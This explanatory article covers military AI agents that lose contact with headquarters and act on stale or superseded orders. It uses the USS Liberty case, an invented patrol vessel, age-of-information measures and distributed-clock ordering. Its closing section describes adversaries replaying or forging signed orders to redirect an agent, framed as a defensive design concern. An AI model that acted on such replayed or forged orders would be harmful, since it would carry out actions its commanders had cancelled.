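# AI agents cut off from command: acting on stale and superseded military orders

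## What it means for an AI agent to be cut off from its command

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built on a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools or machines. A military agent works under orders, which commanders often change. If the agent loses contact with its headquarters, it has only the last orders it received, which the commander may since have altered or cancelled. It must then carry on, stop, or do something in between without knowing whether those orders still reflect what the commander wants.

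### How a headquarters gives orders

A headquarters opens an operation with an operation order (OPORD), the base document that sets out the situation, the mission, each unit's tasks and the limits on what the unit may do. Rewriting the whole order at every change would take too long, so the headquarters issues changes as short, numbered fragmentary orders (FRAGORDs, or FRAGOs in older texts). Each one alters some parts of the earlier order and leaves the rest in force. GulfLINK's *fragmentary order*, an entry from an older Defense Department dictionary, explains that this form spares the headquarters from restating what the base order already contains.

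A fragmentary order (FRAGORD) makes full sense only alongside the orders it amends. "Change the distance to five miles" is of little use to a subordinate who never received the original distance. *Combat Orders*, an appendix to an older Army manual, describes warning orders and fragmentary orders as the normal means of communicating in combat. A warning order gives advance notice of an order to come. According to *Classes Of Orders*, part of an Army training text, it authorises only planning unless it specifically states otherwise.

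Because plans break down, the commander also issues an intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state. Subordinates fall back on it when the plan no longer fits. The Army calls this way of working mission command. It reasons, in the 2012 manual reproduced in The Lightning Press' *ADRP 6-0 Mission Command (2012)*, that no single person ever knows enough to make every important decision in combat. When a route becomes impassable or the enemy does something unexpected, the leader on the spot often understands the situation better than headquarters does. Mission command is still a form of command, and a later manual, which the Army introduced in U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, places it within "command and control", the exercise of authority by a designated commander over assigned forces. Subordinates acting on intent have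 some freedom in how they accomplish the mission, but they may not choose a different one.

It is an open question whether software can take the subordinate's place here. The War on the Rocks commentary *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* argues that the department should direct agents by intent, and that commanders should learn to trust them by observing how they perform when cut off from command. Its author concedes that a person who takes an order becomes answerable for it and an agent does not, so the human commander must take responsibility for every risk. The author's experience comes from a hobby project, a set of agents in a basement that search for underpriced computer hardware. This example makes the proposal concrete but is far from enough to settle whether it would work at sea.

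### What AI agents now do in the US military

Most of the agents in the Department of Defense (rebranded the Department of War by the Trump administration) appear to do desk work. Stanley (2026), the department's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* that the department's GenAI.mil platform had over 60,000 agents. His examples were agents that search the US Code and give guidance on the law of armed conflict. A defence intelligence security official told Washington Technology, in *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

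Agents that plan or recommend are closer to the fighting. On 25 June 2026 the Department of War announced Agent Network, a set of agents for battle management and targeting that it is developing with three regional commands and companies including Palantir and Lumbra. According to its release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. They do not select or strike targets on their own. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that they will recommend courses of action, with humans in supervisory roles.

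Logistics staff have used similar tools in wartime. During the 2026 war with Iran, engineers sitting with the operations staff of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 apps in two weeks, and about half remain in use. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) notes that these figures come from one official in one interview. The same official had earlier described using agents to assess airfields after Spain blocked access.

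Army Cyber Command goes further and lets agents act, though only on computers. It trained them in an isolated test environment before letting them work on the Army's live network. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October that none had strayed so far (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). Eubank says that for now a human stays in the loop for all of the work, and human teams check on the agents daily (MeriTalk, 2026, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*). The command is deciding step by step which tasks to let the agents do alone.

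Software that directs machines is at an earlier stage. In January 2026 the department opened a prize competition worth up to $100 million for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution". In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, who then led the department's autonomous warfare group, asked for systems that take plain-language direction on effects, constraints, timing and priorities, which are much the same things an OPORD contains. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that by 19 November the department was describing software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet, but that it will publish the results only when the competition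 ends.

At least one recent field demonstration shows how such work might be divided between machine and operator. In October DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sent four uncrewed ground vehicles over a range at Fort Knox to find a simulated enemy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, the vehicles moved and detected targets autonomously, but a human operator had to approve any engagement. If the link to the operator fails, the vehicles cannot get permission to fire, but the approval rule does not govern where they drive.

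The department plans to give machines more of this work. Bloomberg News reported in June, in a story carried by NDTV, that targeting doctrine revised in April foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", while the existing weapons-autonomy policy, DoD Directive 3000.09, still requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force. According to the National Law Review, the Army's acting secretary has ordered faster fielding of several autonomous systems, including resupply watercraft, by fiscal year 2028. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the new command to reach initial capability.

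Losing communications matters more when an AI agent directs a vessel than when it only makes recommendations. A recommending agent that works from old orders produces a bad recommendation, but a person can still catch it. When the agent directs the vessel, no one has that chance once the link is down. Doing nothing also has effects, because a ship that gets no new instruction from the agent continues on its course or drifts.

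### Losing contact

A unit is communications-denied when it cannot exchange messages with its headquarters. The cause may be enemy jamming, damage, distance, or radio silence imposed by its own side, and it affects which messages still get through. Under radio silence, a ship can usually receive orders but cannot acknowledge them or ask what they mean. A jammer close to the ship can block incoming orders while the ship's own reports still get through, and staff at headquarters may then assume that their orders are arriving too. When contact returns, a relay that stores messages and forwards them later can deliver an old one after a newer one, or deliver the same one twice.

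An agent can keep working through such a break only if its model runs on board or nearby, because one that depends on a distant data centre stops when the link does. The department is now buying hardware that would remove this dependence. Stanley described self-contained computing units of up to one megawatt, for use "even in completely disconnected environments" and aboard anything from ships to trucks. He presented them as a way to analyse drone footage, sensor data and signals, and did not mention agents that command vessels, but the same hardware could keep an agent running after it loses contact with headquarters. At least one company already advertises something close to this. Scout AI claims that its Fury Orchestrator can run mixed uncrewed fleets when communications are degraded. NextGen Defense repeats the claim and shows the company's own footage.

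### An invented example: the patrol vessel

The vessel, orders and times in this example are invented. A planning agent runs an uncrewed patrol vessel, turning text orders into courses, speeds and reports. Research is moving in this direction. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes studies in which an operator gives intent-level guidance to a supervisory agent, which assigns tasks to a team of underwater vehicles.

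At 0600 the headquarters issues an OPORD, and over the morning it issues three FRAGORDs. An adversary jams the link from 0930 to 1130.

| Order | Issued | Reaches the vessel | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPORD | 0600 | Before the jamming | Patrol area A until 1800 and report contacts |
| FRAGORD 1 | 0900 | Before the jamming; a relayed second copy at 1220 | Move to area B and shadow a named ship |
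| FRAGORD 2 | 1000 | 1210 | Stop shadowing; keep a distance of 10 nautical miles |
| FRAGORD 3 | 1100 | 1130 | FRAGORD 2 stands, except that the distance is now 5 nautical miles |

From 1100 onwards, anyone at headquarters can tell that the commander wants the vessel to stop shadowing the ship and stay 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) away from it. But the vessel receives order 1, then order 3, then order 2, then order 1 again.

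### Stale, superseded, out of sequence, missing

A stale order is one old enough that it may no longer reflect what the commander wants. At 0945 the vessel is shadowing the named ship under FRAGORD 1, and the link has been down for 15 minutes. Nobody has changed the order, so the agent is doing what it should. It has no way to confirm this, because that depends on information that is not in FRAGORD 1: what the other ship is doing, what the headquarters has learned since 0900, and whether the commander would give the same order again. Age alone does not show whether an order is stale either, since an order to chase something may be out of date in ten minutes, while a standing instruction to report contacts may hold for months.

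At 1000 the headquarters issues FRAGORD 2. The instruction to shadow is now superseded because a later valid order has replaced it, whether or not the vessel has received that order. The agent's records are the same at 1001 as they were at 0959, but the shadowing is no longer authorised. The agent can estimate from on board how stale an instruction is, but it cannot tell from its records alone whether the headquarters has superseded it. Until the replacement arrives, the agent does not know whether one exists. Afterwards, its doubt is about which earlier instructions still apply, because a FRAGORD replaces only part of what came before. FRAGORD 2 cancels the shadowing but contains nothing about reporting contacts, so that duty carries over from the OPORD.

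When FRAGORD 3 arrives at 1130, the agent can tell that an order is missing. The numbers jump from 1 to 3, which is an order gap, and FRAGORD 3 refers to a FRAGORD 2 that the agent does not have. FRAGORD 2 has been missing since 1000, but there was no sign of it on board until FRAGORD 3 got through. The agent can now be quite sure that the headquarters issued another order and that the order set some distance. It does not know the rest, including that the shadowing is over. It could easily make the mistake of combining the two orders it has and continuing to shadow the ship from 5 miles away, which would satisfy the wording of both FRAGORD 1 and FRAGORD 3 but be contrary to what the commander wants.

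FRAGORD 2 finally arrives at 1210, out of sequence, meaning in a different position from the one in which headquarters issued it. The agent now has every order but can't be sure which was issued first. If it simply obeys the latest arrival, it will make two mistakes. It will move out to 10 miles at 1210, then go back to shadowing the ship at 1220, when the second copy of FRAGORD 1 arrives. That copy is old, superseded and out of sequence all at once, which shows that these conditions overlap.

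All of these errors can occur without agentic misalignment, in which a model chooses a harmful action to pursue a goal, against the interests or instructions of those who deployed it. The agent on the patrol vessel can be entirely obedient and still end up beside a ship that its commander told it to leave alone.

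## How orders go out of date before the agent knows it

FRAGORD 2 took two hours and ten minutes to reach the patrol vessel. Jamming explains the first 90 minutes, but the link came back at 1130 and the order did not arrive until 1210. The radio link is only one part of the path between a commander's decision and a subordinate's action, and the last 40 minutes of delay occurred elsewhere on that path.

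### The path of an order

An order passes through decision, drafting, release, relay, receipt and execution. The commander decides using reports that took time to arrive, so an order can be out of date from the start. While staff draft the new order, the earlier one remains in force although the commander no longer wants it, so it is stale but not yet superseded. An officer with the necessary authority then approves the text and releases it to a communications centre.

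Operators there send urgent messages first, so a later urgent order can overtake an earlier, less urgent one even if nobody makes a mistake. Each relay station along the way can delay a message, lose it or send it to the wrong place. To guard against loss, a sender may transmit the order again when no acknowledgement comes back, or send it by two routes at once. If both copies get through, the slower one arrives as a duplicate, as the second copy of FRAGORD 1 did at 1220.

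The receiver has to be listening to the right channel to get the order, and carrying it out takes more time. A ship needs hours to withdraw 100 miles, and headquarters may change the order again while the ship is on its way.

### USS Liberty, June 1967

Most of these faults affected the USS Liberty within 24 hours in June 1967. The US Navy ship was gathering intelligence for the National Security Agency (NSA) off the Sinai coast during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. On the evening of 7 June, its superiors decided to move it farther offshore. Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked it shortly after 1200 the next day, before any of the orders to move had reached it.

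NSA's *Remember the Liberty* reprints a House subcommittee's 1971 account of what happened to five messages about the move. Times are in GMT, two hours behind the ship's clocks, and distances are in nautical miles.

| Message | Released | Broadcast to the ship | What happened on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff: stay 20 miles from Egypt and 15 from Israel | 7 June, 2241 | 8 June, 2135 | The Pentagon held it for over 14 hours, then misrouted it to the Philippines |
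| Joint Chiefs of Staff: cancel the first message and stay 100 miles away | 8 June, 0110 | Never | The Pentagon misrouted it twice, and the NSA filed it |
| Navy headquarters in Europe, to the Sixth Fleet: carry out the 100-mile order | 8 June, 0455 | Not addressed to the ship | It reached the fleet at 0518 |
| European Command: carry out the 100-mile order | 8 June, 0625 | 8 June, 1646 | Staff used two routes, and a station in Germany lost one copy |
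| Sixth Fleet, to the ship: stay 100 miles away | 8 June, 0917 | 8 June, 1525 | It went by way of Morocco and Greece |

The ship had missed an order even before the first of these. On 5 June the commander of the Sixth Fleet, the US fleet in the Mediterranean, told all his ships and aircraft to stay at least 100 miles from the coasts of the countries at war. The Liberty joined his fleet on 7 June with its own orders, which let it come within 12.5 miles of Egypt and 6.5 of Israel. According to the subcommittee, the commander did nothing that day to bring it under the 100-mile rule. Reports from the ship were also slow to reach him. One giving its position took about fifteen and a half hours, according to an official NSA history.

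At 2350 on 7 June, an officer on the Joint Chiefs' staff tried to save time by telephoning the 100-mile limit to the Navy's European headquarters. A duty officer there had a message to the fleet ready eleven minutes later, but his superior would not release it. The caller had skipped a level of command, and the headquarters accepted oral orders to move ships only from an admiral or general, or with firm evidence of a written order. The superior therefore asked for the written order's date-time group, the stamp that identifies a message. The Joint Chiefs had not yet released that order, and the superior's staff did not get the stamp until 0325. European Command was slow to help because it assumed that the Navy was already acting. The rule on oral orders was a sensible protection against false or garbled ones, but it delayed a genuine order by about three and a half hours.

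The Sixth Fleet acknowledged the order at about 0440 and took more than four hours to pass it on. The NSA attributes the delay to preparations for a press conference aboard an aircraft carrier and to other urgent traffic. The subcommittee points out that the fleet commander could have used a voice circuit. Once he released the message, it waited over an hour behind eight messages at the two highest of the four precedence levels, one flash and seven immediate. A clerk then sent it to Morocco, not knowing that the Liberty had switched to the broadcast from Asmara in Ethiopia. The ship had announced this change days earlier to 34 addressees, including the fleet commander.

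If the Liberty had still been at its post that evening, it would have received the orders out of sequence. The 100-mile order went out at 1525, and the cancelled order, with its limits of 20 and 15 miles, followed six hours later. A receiver that obeyed whichever order arrived last would have taken the cancelled limits as current. *Attack on USS Liberty (AGTR-5)* (Cox, 2017) adds that just before the attack the ship did receive another message, directing it to act on a Joint Chiefs order that it did not have. The patrol vessel is in a similar position when FRAGORD 3 arrives at 1130.

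The attack killed 34 people. The subcommittee counted 75 wounded, while *Attack on the USS Liberty*, a military research paper, gives 171 injured. A Department of Defense chronology calls it "extremely unlikely" that the ship could have received the Joint Chiefs' 100-mile order and acted on it in time, and notes that European Command also had to issue an order to implement it. That may be right about the communications, but the ship was fast enough. At its speed of 18 knots, it could have covered more than 130 miles between the fleet's acknowledgement and the attack, but only about 50 after the fleet released its own order at 0917.

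The attackers were also acting on a superseded order. The Israeli torpedo boats had permission to fire, but the head of the Israeli navy withdrew it as soon as his staff briefed him. According to Cox, the men on the boats did not know this when they fired the torpedo that killed 25 of the ship's crew. He writes that Congress investigated the American failures and the Navy overhauled its communications, but that nobody with significant authority answered for the errors.

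All the delays in the table came from errors on the ship's own side, at headquarters and relay stations that the crew could not observe. The NSA history reports loud jamming of the ship's voice circuit, but only during the attack and intermittently afterwards.

### What an agent can infer from silence

An agent that receives no new orders may have missed some. If headquarters issues revisions at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance that it issues none in t hours is exp(−λt). With an average of one revision every two hours, λ is 0.5, and the chance of no revision in two hours is exp(−1), or about 37%.

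The patrol vessel last had a working link at 0930, so the model's calculation starts from then. At 1001, the modelled probability that FRAGORD 1 still stands is 77%, but headquarters had superseded part of it at 1000. That doesn't make the estimate wrong, since events with a 23% chance happen fairly often.

These figures apply when the agent knows that the link is dead, because then it would hear nothing whatever the headquarters did. Over a link that certainly works and always delivers, silence would mean that no revision exists. An agent will often be somewhere in between. Let it put the chance of a dead link at 0.3 before the silence begins, and assume that a working link delivers every revision at once. It can then hear nothing for two hours in two ways:

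- The link is dead, which has a chance of 0.30.
- The link works and the headquarters has issued nothing, which has a chance of 0.7 × 0.37, or about 0.26.

Silence therefore has a total chance of about 0.56. The chance that the headquarters has issued nothing is still 0.37, and in every such case the agent hears nothing. Dividing 0.37 by 0.56 gives 66%. If p is the prior chance of a dead link, the general formula is:

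P(no revision, given silence) = exp(−λt) / (p + (1 − p) exp(−λt))

After two hours of silence, the agent puts the chance that its order still stands at 66%, up from the 37% based on elapsed time alone. The chance that the link is dead also rises, from 30% to 54%. Silence is reassuring only if the link works, and that becomes less likely as the silence continues. The chance that the order still stands falls to 34% after four hours and 15% after six. Whether 66% is enough to carry on depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

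A communications link should count as working only if the whole path from sender to recipient works, not just the radio. The Liberty was listening to the correct broadcast, but the Pentagon had sent the ship's orders to the Philippines. The crew could not have discovered this by testing their receiver.

The model is also too optimistic because it treats broken links and changes of plan as unrelated. Researchers on communication networks often make this assumption. *Version Age of Information with Contact Mobility in Gossip Networks* (2025), for example, assumes that a source revises its information at random times that are independent of the contacts through which the news spreads. This makes the mathematics manageable, but it fits jamming badly. An adversary has most reason to jam when it is about to act, and its actions also make the headquarters change the plan. In the invented example,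 the headquarters issued one FRAGORD in the three and a half hours before the jamming and two during the two hours of jamming.

Suppose revisions come twice as often while the link is dead, at one per hour. The 66% then falls to about 53%, and if the agent knows that an adversary is jamming it, the 37% falls to 14%. The common cause of communication failures and revised orders does not have to be hostile. In June 1967, the crisis that led the Joint Chiefs to move the Liberty also brought heavy urgent traffic, and some of it was ahead of the Liberty's orders.

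### Age of information

A headquarters that sends updates more often over a slow link can make the problem of stale orders worse. Engineers measure staleness by age of information, which Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, define as the current time minus the timestamp of the freshest update received. The age grows by one minute every minute until a newer update arrives. It then drops, but not to zero, because the update took time to arrive.

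Kaul, Yates and Gruteser worked out the average age in 2012 for a simple queue, in which a link sends messages one at a time in order of arrival. Updates arrive at random, and the time that each takes to send also varies at random. The average age is:

(1/μ)(1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ))

Here μ is the rate at which the link can send messages, and ρ is the load, or the rate at which updates arrive divided by μ. The term 1/ρ is large when updates are rare. The last term is large when the link is nearly full and messages pile up.

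Suppose a link takes ten minutes on average to handle a message. The average age is lowest, at about 35 minutes, when an update is sent about every 19 minutes, a load of 0.53. Sending an update every 11 minutes, a load of 0.9, raises the average age to about 102 minutes, which is hardly better than the 110 minutes that result from sending one every 100 minutes. At the best setting, the link is idle 47% of the time, which would look wasteful to anyone trying to send as many messages as possible.

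One remedy is to let each new update replace the one the link is sending. The formula then loses its last term, and the average age at a load of 0.9 drops from 102 minutes to 21. Yates and colleagues warn that this benefit depends on how sending times vary. If every message takes exactly ten minutes and updates arrive at three times the link's capacity, newer updates interrupt most messages before they finish. Only about 5% get through, and the average age is 67 minutes.

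A more serious obstacle is that a new FRAGORD does not make the previous one unnecessary, as a new status update, such as a ship's position, does. A relay that discarded FRAGORD 2 when FRAGORD 3 arrived would discard the instruction to stop shadowing. The headquarters could let the relay discard older messages only if each new message restated the whole order, and such messages would take longer to send.

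Age is also a poor guide to whether information is wrong. Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues (2019), in *The Age of Incorrect Information*, object that age keeps rising even while the receiver's information is correct. They also find error counts inadequate, because an error can do more harm the longer it lasts, as when a monitor wrongly shows a normal temperature while a machine overheats. Their measure, in its simplest form, is zero while the receiver's information is correct and otherwise equals the time since it was last correct.

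The Israeli navy lost a correct identification of the USS Liberty because it discarded contacts by age. Cox recounts that an intelligence officer identified the ship early on the morning of the attack. By late morning the contact was old, so staff removed it from the plot, as their procedures required. The knowledge that an American ship was in the area was then lost at the 1100 change of watch. The ship was still in the area and the identification was still correct, although the recorded position was out of date.

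A third measure counts revisions instead of minutes. Yates (2021), in *The Age of Gossip in Networks*, uses the number of versions by which a receiver is out of date. This "version age" does not grow while the source leaves its information unchanged, as *Age of Information in Gossip Networks* (2023) explains. The three measures diverge on the patrol vessel if the agent goes on believing that it should shadow the ship:

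| Time | Event | Age of information | Version age | Age of incorrect information about the shadowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0959 | The link is down | 59 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 1001 | The headquarters has issued FRAGORD 2 | 61 minutes | 1 | 1 minute |
| 1129 | The headquarters has issued FRAGORD 3 | 149 minutes | 2 | 89 minutes |
| 1130 | FRAGORD 3 arrives | 30 minutes | 0 | 90 minutes |
| 1210 | FRAGORD 2 arrives | 70 minutes | 0 | 130 minutes, then 0 |

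At 1130 the first two measures improve sharply, although the agent is still wrong about its main task. They depend only on when the newest order arrived, so a missing earlier order doesn't affect them. Only the age of incorrect information keeps rising until 1210.

The agent can work out only the first measure, since the other two depend on what the headquarters has issued. The headquarters also lacks information during jamming. While the jammer blocks acknowledgements, it cannot tell whether the vessel has turned away or is still shadowing the ship because FRAGORD 2 never arrived. Maatouk and colleagues assume that acknowledgements return instantly, so their sender always knows what the receiver believes.

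## How an agent can work out which order is current

By 1220 the patrol vessel has received every order, and one of them twice. The agent now has enough information to work out what the commander wants, if it considers more than when each message arrived. It can have up to six pieces of information about each message: the text, the issuer, the time of issue, the time of receipt, the order's number, and some proof of origin, such as a code or a digital signature. The agent records the time of receipt itself, so it has little reason to doubt it, but delays can make orders arrive in a different sequence from the one in which they were issued.

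### Sorting the orders

A careful agent would take each incoming order through six steps:

1. Check the proof of origin, and set the order aside if the check fails.
2. Look up the issuer and number in the log. If the order is already there, the new message is only a copy.
3. Place the order in its issuer's sequence and note any missing numbers.
4. Check that the log contains every earlier order on which the text depends.
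5. Rebuild the standing instructions, meaning everything the vessel is currently supposed to do. Start from the OPORD and apply the amendments in the sequence in which the headquarters issued them.
6. If orders from different headquarters conflict, decide which one prevails.

Ordinary code can handle the log and the numbers. Steps 4 and 5 are harder because staff write orders in prose and do not always make clear what a sentence depends on. Modern War Institute's *Fragmentary Order (FRAGO) 02 to Operations Order (OPORD) 25-06* (2025), a sample order for a fictional battle over the Suwałki corridor between Poland and Lithuania, sets out the mission and the commander's intent in full. It does not restate the rules of engagement, but says that they are unchanged and that units must positively identify their targets. A unit that never received FRAGO 01 can't tell whether "unchanged" refers to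 the rules in the base order or to a revision in FRAGO 01. Its only clue that it may have the wrong rules is the number 02 at the top of the page.

Amendments to an order build up quickly. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), on planning for large-scale combat, calls any order an "interim product" and mentions daily fragmentary orders as part of a division's routine. After three weeks of daily orders, an agent would have about 20 amendments to combine.

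The Army is more exact about what has changed when it replaces its own manuals. The library record for the U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) lists the parts of a manual dated 5 May 2014 that it supersedes (chapters 4, 8 to 10 and 14 to 15, and Appendices A to D). If every FRAGORD came with a list like this, the agent would not have to infer from prose which lines had changed.

### Four rules on the patrol vessel

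A simpler agent might skip most of these steps and follow a single rule. Under "latest received", it applies each order as it arrives, so the newest arrival prevails where two conflict. Under "latest issued" or "highest number", it sorts its orders by time of issue or by number and applies them in that sequence. Under "hold when a number is missing", it applies nothing that comes after a gap until the gap is filled.

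| Rule | 1130: FRAGORD 3 arrives | 1210: FRAGORD 2 arrives | 1220: FRAGORD 1 arrives again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest received | Shadow from 5 miles | Stop shadowing; stay 10 miles away | Shadow from 10 miles |
| Latest issued | Shadow from 5 miles | Stop shadowing; stay 5 miles away | No change |
| Highest number | Shadow from 5 miles | Stop shadowing; stay 5 miles away | No change |
| Hold when a number is missing | Shadow at no set distance | Stop shadowing; stay 5 miles away | No change |

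At all three times, the commander wants the vessel to stop shadowing and stay 5 miles away. The "latest received" rule never produces this result, and at 1220 it reinstates the cancelled order to shadow.

At 1130 all four rules fail because FRAGORD 3 amends FRAGORD 2, and the agent cannot apply it without the earlier order. The agent can't tell whether 5 miles is a distance from the ship or from the coast, or whether it is a minimum or a maximum, so "Shadow from 5 miles" is a guess. An agent that holds avoids guessing but continues the cancelled task. The most accurate log entry at 1130 would be that the agent's task is unknown, because headquarters issued an order between 0900 and 1100 that the agent has not seen.

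The "latest issued" and "highest number" rules work from 1210 onwards only because the agent uses them to sort the orders. If it used them to choose a single order and ignored anything older, it would discard FRAGORD 2 at 1210 and shadow the ship from 5 miles for the rest of the day.

The two rules give the same results here because a single headquarters numbers its orders as it issues them, but they can differ in other conditions. The Modern War Institute's sample order gives times in Zulu, the military name for Greenwich time, and lists local time as two hours ahead. Confusing the two could move FRAGORD 1 from 0900 to 1100, which would put it after FRAGORD 2. Numbers can also mislead. If a headquarters started again from 1 each January, an agent that always followed the highest-numbered order would go on obeying December's orders.

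Holding is the most cautious of the four rules, but an adversary who jammed only FRAGORD 2 could stop the agent from applying any later order it received. The headquarters can limit the damage by restating the whole order from time to time, so that the agent can start again from the restated order and ignore the gap.

### Why the sequence changes the result

The standing instructions can be written as a pair, (task, distance). After the OPORD they are (patrol, none), and each FRAGORD overwrites part of the pair:

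- FRAGORD 1 changes the task to "shadow".
- FRAGORD 2 changes the task to "keep clear" and the distance to 10.
- FRAGORD 3 changes the distance to 5.

Applied in the sequence of issue, they give:

(patrol, none) → (shadow, none) → (keep clear, 10) → (keep clear, 5)

Applied in the sequence of arrival, including the second copy of FRAGORD 1, they give:

(patrol, none) → (shadow, none) → (shadow, 5) → (keep clear, 10) → (shadow, 10)

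The agent has used the same three orders, and both entries are wrong.

Two operations commute if they give the same result in either sequence. FRAGORDs 1 and 3 commute because they change different entries. FRAGORD 2 changes both entries, so it commutes with neither of the others. The three orders have six possible sequences, and only one ends at the correct result, (keep clear, 5). Of the other five, two give only the correct task, two give only the correct distance, and one gives neither.

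The wording of an order affects how much harm a duplicate can do. "The distance is now 5 miles" has the same effect however many times in a row the agent applies it. "Reduce the distance by 5 miles" would take the vessel from 10 miles to 5, and a second copy would take it to zero. A headquarters that expects duplicates should state the new value instead of the change.

### Two headquarters

An agent can sort orders from one headquarters by their sequence numbers. But suppose a task group commander at sea, who is junior to the vessel's headquarters, can also give the vessel orders and numbers them separately. At 1030 the commander issues Order 1, directing the vessel to close to 2 miles and photograph the named ship. The agent can't tell from the numbers 1 and 2 whether this order came before or after FRAGORD 2.

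Computer scientists have a general form of this problem, since the machines in a network also send each other messages that arrive late. In 1978 Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined a relation called "happened before" that does not use clocks at all. It has three conditions:

- If two events occur in the same place, such as one headquarters, the earlier one happened before the later one.
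- The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
- If *a* happened before *b*, and *b* happened before *c*, then *a* happened before *c*.

In Lamport's sense, two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other, which means that neither can have influenced the other. Suppose the agent steers closer to the ship at 1005, which by the clock is five minutes after headquarters issued FRAGORD 2. The two events are still concurrent, because no news of the order had reached the vessel, so the agent's manoeuvre conflicts with the order but does not disobey it.

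Lamport then gives each participant a counter. The participant advances it between events and stamps the count on every message it sends. When it receives a message, it moves its own counter past the stamp. If one event happened before another, it always has the lower count, but a lower count doesn't mean that an event happened first. A headquarters that sends many messages will have a high count, so its orders can rank as later than an unrelated order that someone else issued an hour afterwards. When counts are equal, Lamport breaks the tie with an arbitrary ranking of the participants.

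The result is a single sequence that everyone agrees on, but part of it may be arbitrary. That is acceptable for deciding which computer uses a shared resource next, which is Lamport's own example, but not for deciding how close to go to another country's ship. The method also has the weakness of the "hold" rule, because a computer may carry out a command only when it knows of every command with an earlier stamp. The failure of one participant therefore halts all the others. A patrol vessel that followed this method could not act on its headquarters' orders while the task group was silent.

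Counters also miss anything people do outside the system. In Lamport's example, someone enters a request on one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request there. The second request can get the lower count, because no computer took part in the call. The caller can prevent this by passing on the first request's stamp, so that the friend can ask for a later one. When the order to move the USS Liberty came by telephone in June 1967, the Navy officer asked for a date-time group, which is a stamp of this kind.

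The other remedy is to use accurate clocks. Lamport gives the error of a typical crystal clock as about one part in a million, or less than a tenth of a second a day, so it would hardly drift during two hours of jamming. Deliberate interference is a bigger danger. In the Modern War Institute's sample order, false satellite-navigation signals are expected, and units synchronise their clocks every two hours. Many systems also take their time from these signals. Even perfect clocks would show only that Order 1 came 30 minutes after FRAGORD 2, not whether the task group knew about FRAGORD 2 when it wrote Order 1.

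Vector clocks do show this. Anderson (2007), in *The meaning of "time" in a distributed system*, a set of lecture slides, dates them to work by Mattern in 1989. Instead of one count, each message carries a list, with one count for every participant. To keep the lists short, let them count only amendments to the vessel's orders, first the headquarters' and then the task group's. The headquarters stamps FRAGORD 2 as (2, 0), because it has issued two FRAGORDs and has seen no orders from the task group. The stamp on Order 1 depends on what the task group has received:

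- If it has seen only FRAGORD 1, the stamp is (1, 1).
- If it has also seen FRAGORD 2, the stamp is (2, 1).

One order comes after another if none of the counts in its stamp is lower and at least one is higher. So (2, 1) comes after (2, 0), and the task group had received FRAGORD 2 when it issued Order 1. The stamps (1, 1) and (2, 0) are each higher in one position, so those orders are concurrent, meaning neither staff had received the other's order when it issued its own.

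The agent can also use the stamps to detect a missing order early. Suppose Order 1, stamped (2, 1), reaches the vessel at 1035 by short-range radio, which the jammer does not block. The agent has only FRAGORD 1, so it learns 55 minutes before FRAGORD 3 arrives that the headquarters has issued another.

### When "later prevails" and "higher prevails" disagree

No clock or counter can settle which headquarters the vessel should obey. That takes a rule of precedence. Under "later prevails", the newest order wins, on the assumption that whoever wrote it had the newest information. Under "higher prevails", the senior headquarters wins. (Developers of language models use a version of this second rule, an instruction hierarchy that ranks instructions by their source.)

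If the vessel had received both FRAGORD 2 and Order 1 by 1035, "later prevails" would send it to within 2 miles of the ship, while "higher prevails" would keep it 10 miles away. FRAGORD 3 would resolve the conflict at 1100 because it is both later and from the senior headquarters, but by then the vessel could have closed in and been seen.

If the stamp on Order 1 is (1, 1), there is a good case for "higher prevails". The task group did not know that the headquarters had called off the shadowing, so it matters little that its order came later. The case is much less clear if the stamp is (2, 1), because the task group knew about FRAGORD 2 and still ordered the vessel in. It may have had permission to make an exception, exceeded its authority, or seen something that the headquarters could not. An agent that always obeyed the senior headquarters would lose the benefit of a commander on the spot,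 which is the main argument for mission command.

The two staffs could avoid most of these conflicts by agreeing beforehand on who controls what. For example, the headquarters might set the minimum distance, and the task group might choose the vessel's course outside it. Order 1 would then be invalid no matter when it was issued, and the agent would not have to judge anyone's motives.

### Replayed, forged and unverifiable orders

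So far every order has been genuine. If an adversary can transmit on the vessel's channel, the agent also needs proof of origin. A valid digital signature shows that someone with the right key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the order is recent, or that the commander still wants it.

An adversary who recorded FRAGORD 1 at 0900 could transmit it again at 1220 with the signature intact. The agent could not distinguish this replay from the copy that the relay delivers by accident, but it can ignore both because FRAGORD 1 is already in its log. The signature must cover the order's number and time of issue as well as its text, or the adversary could relabel the old order as FRAGORD 4. The agent must also keep its log safe, because if it restarts without one, every replay will look new.

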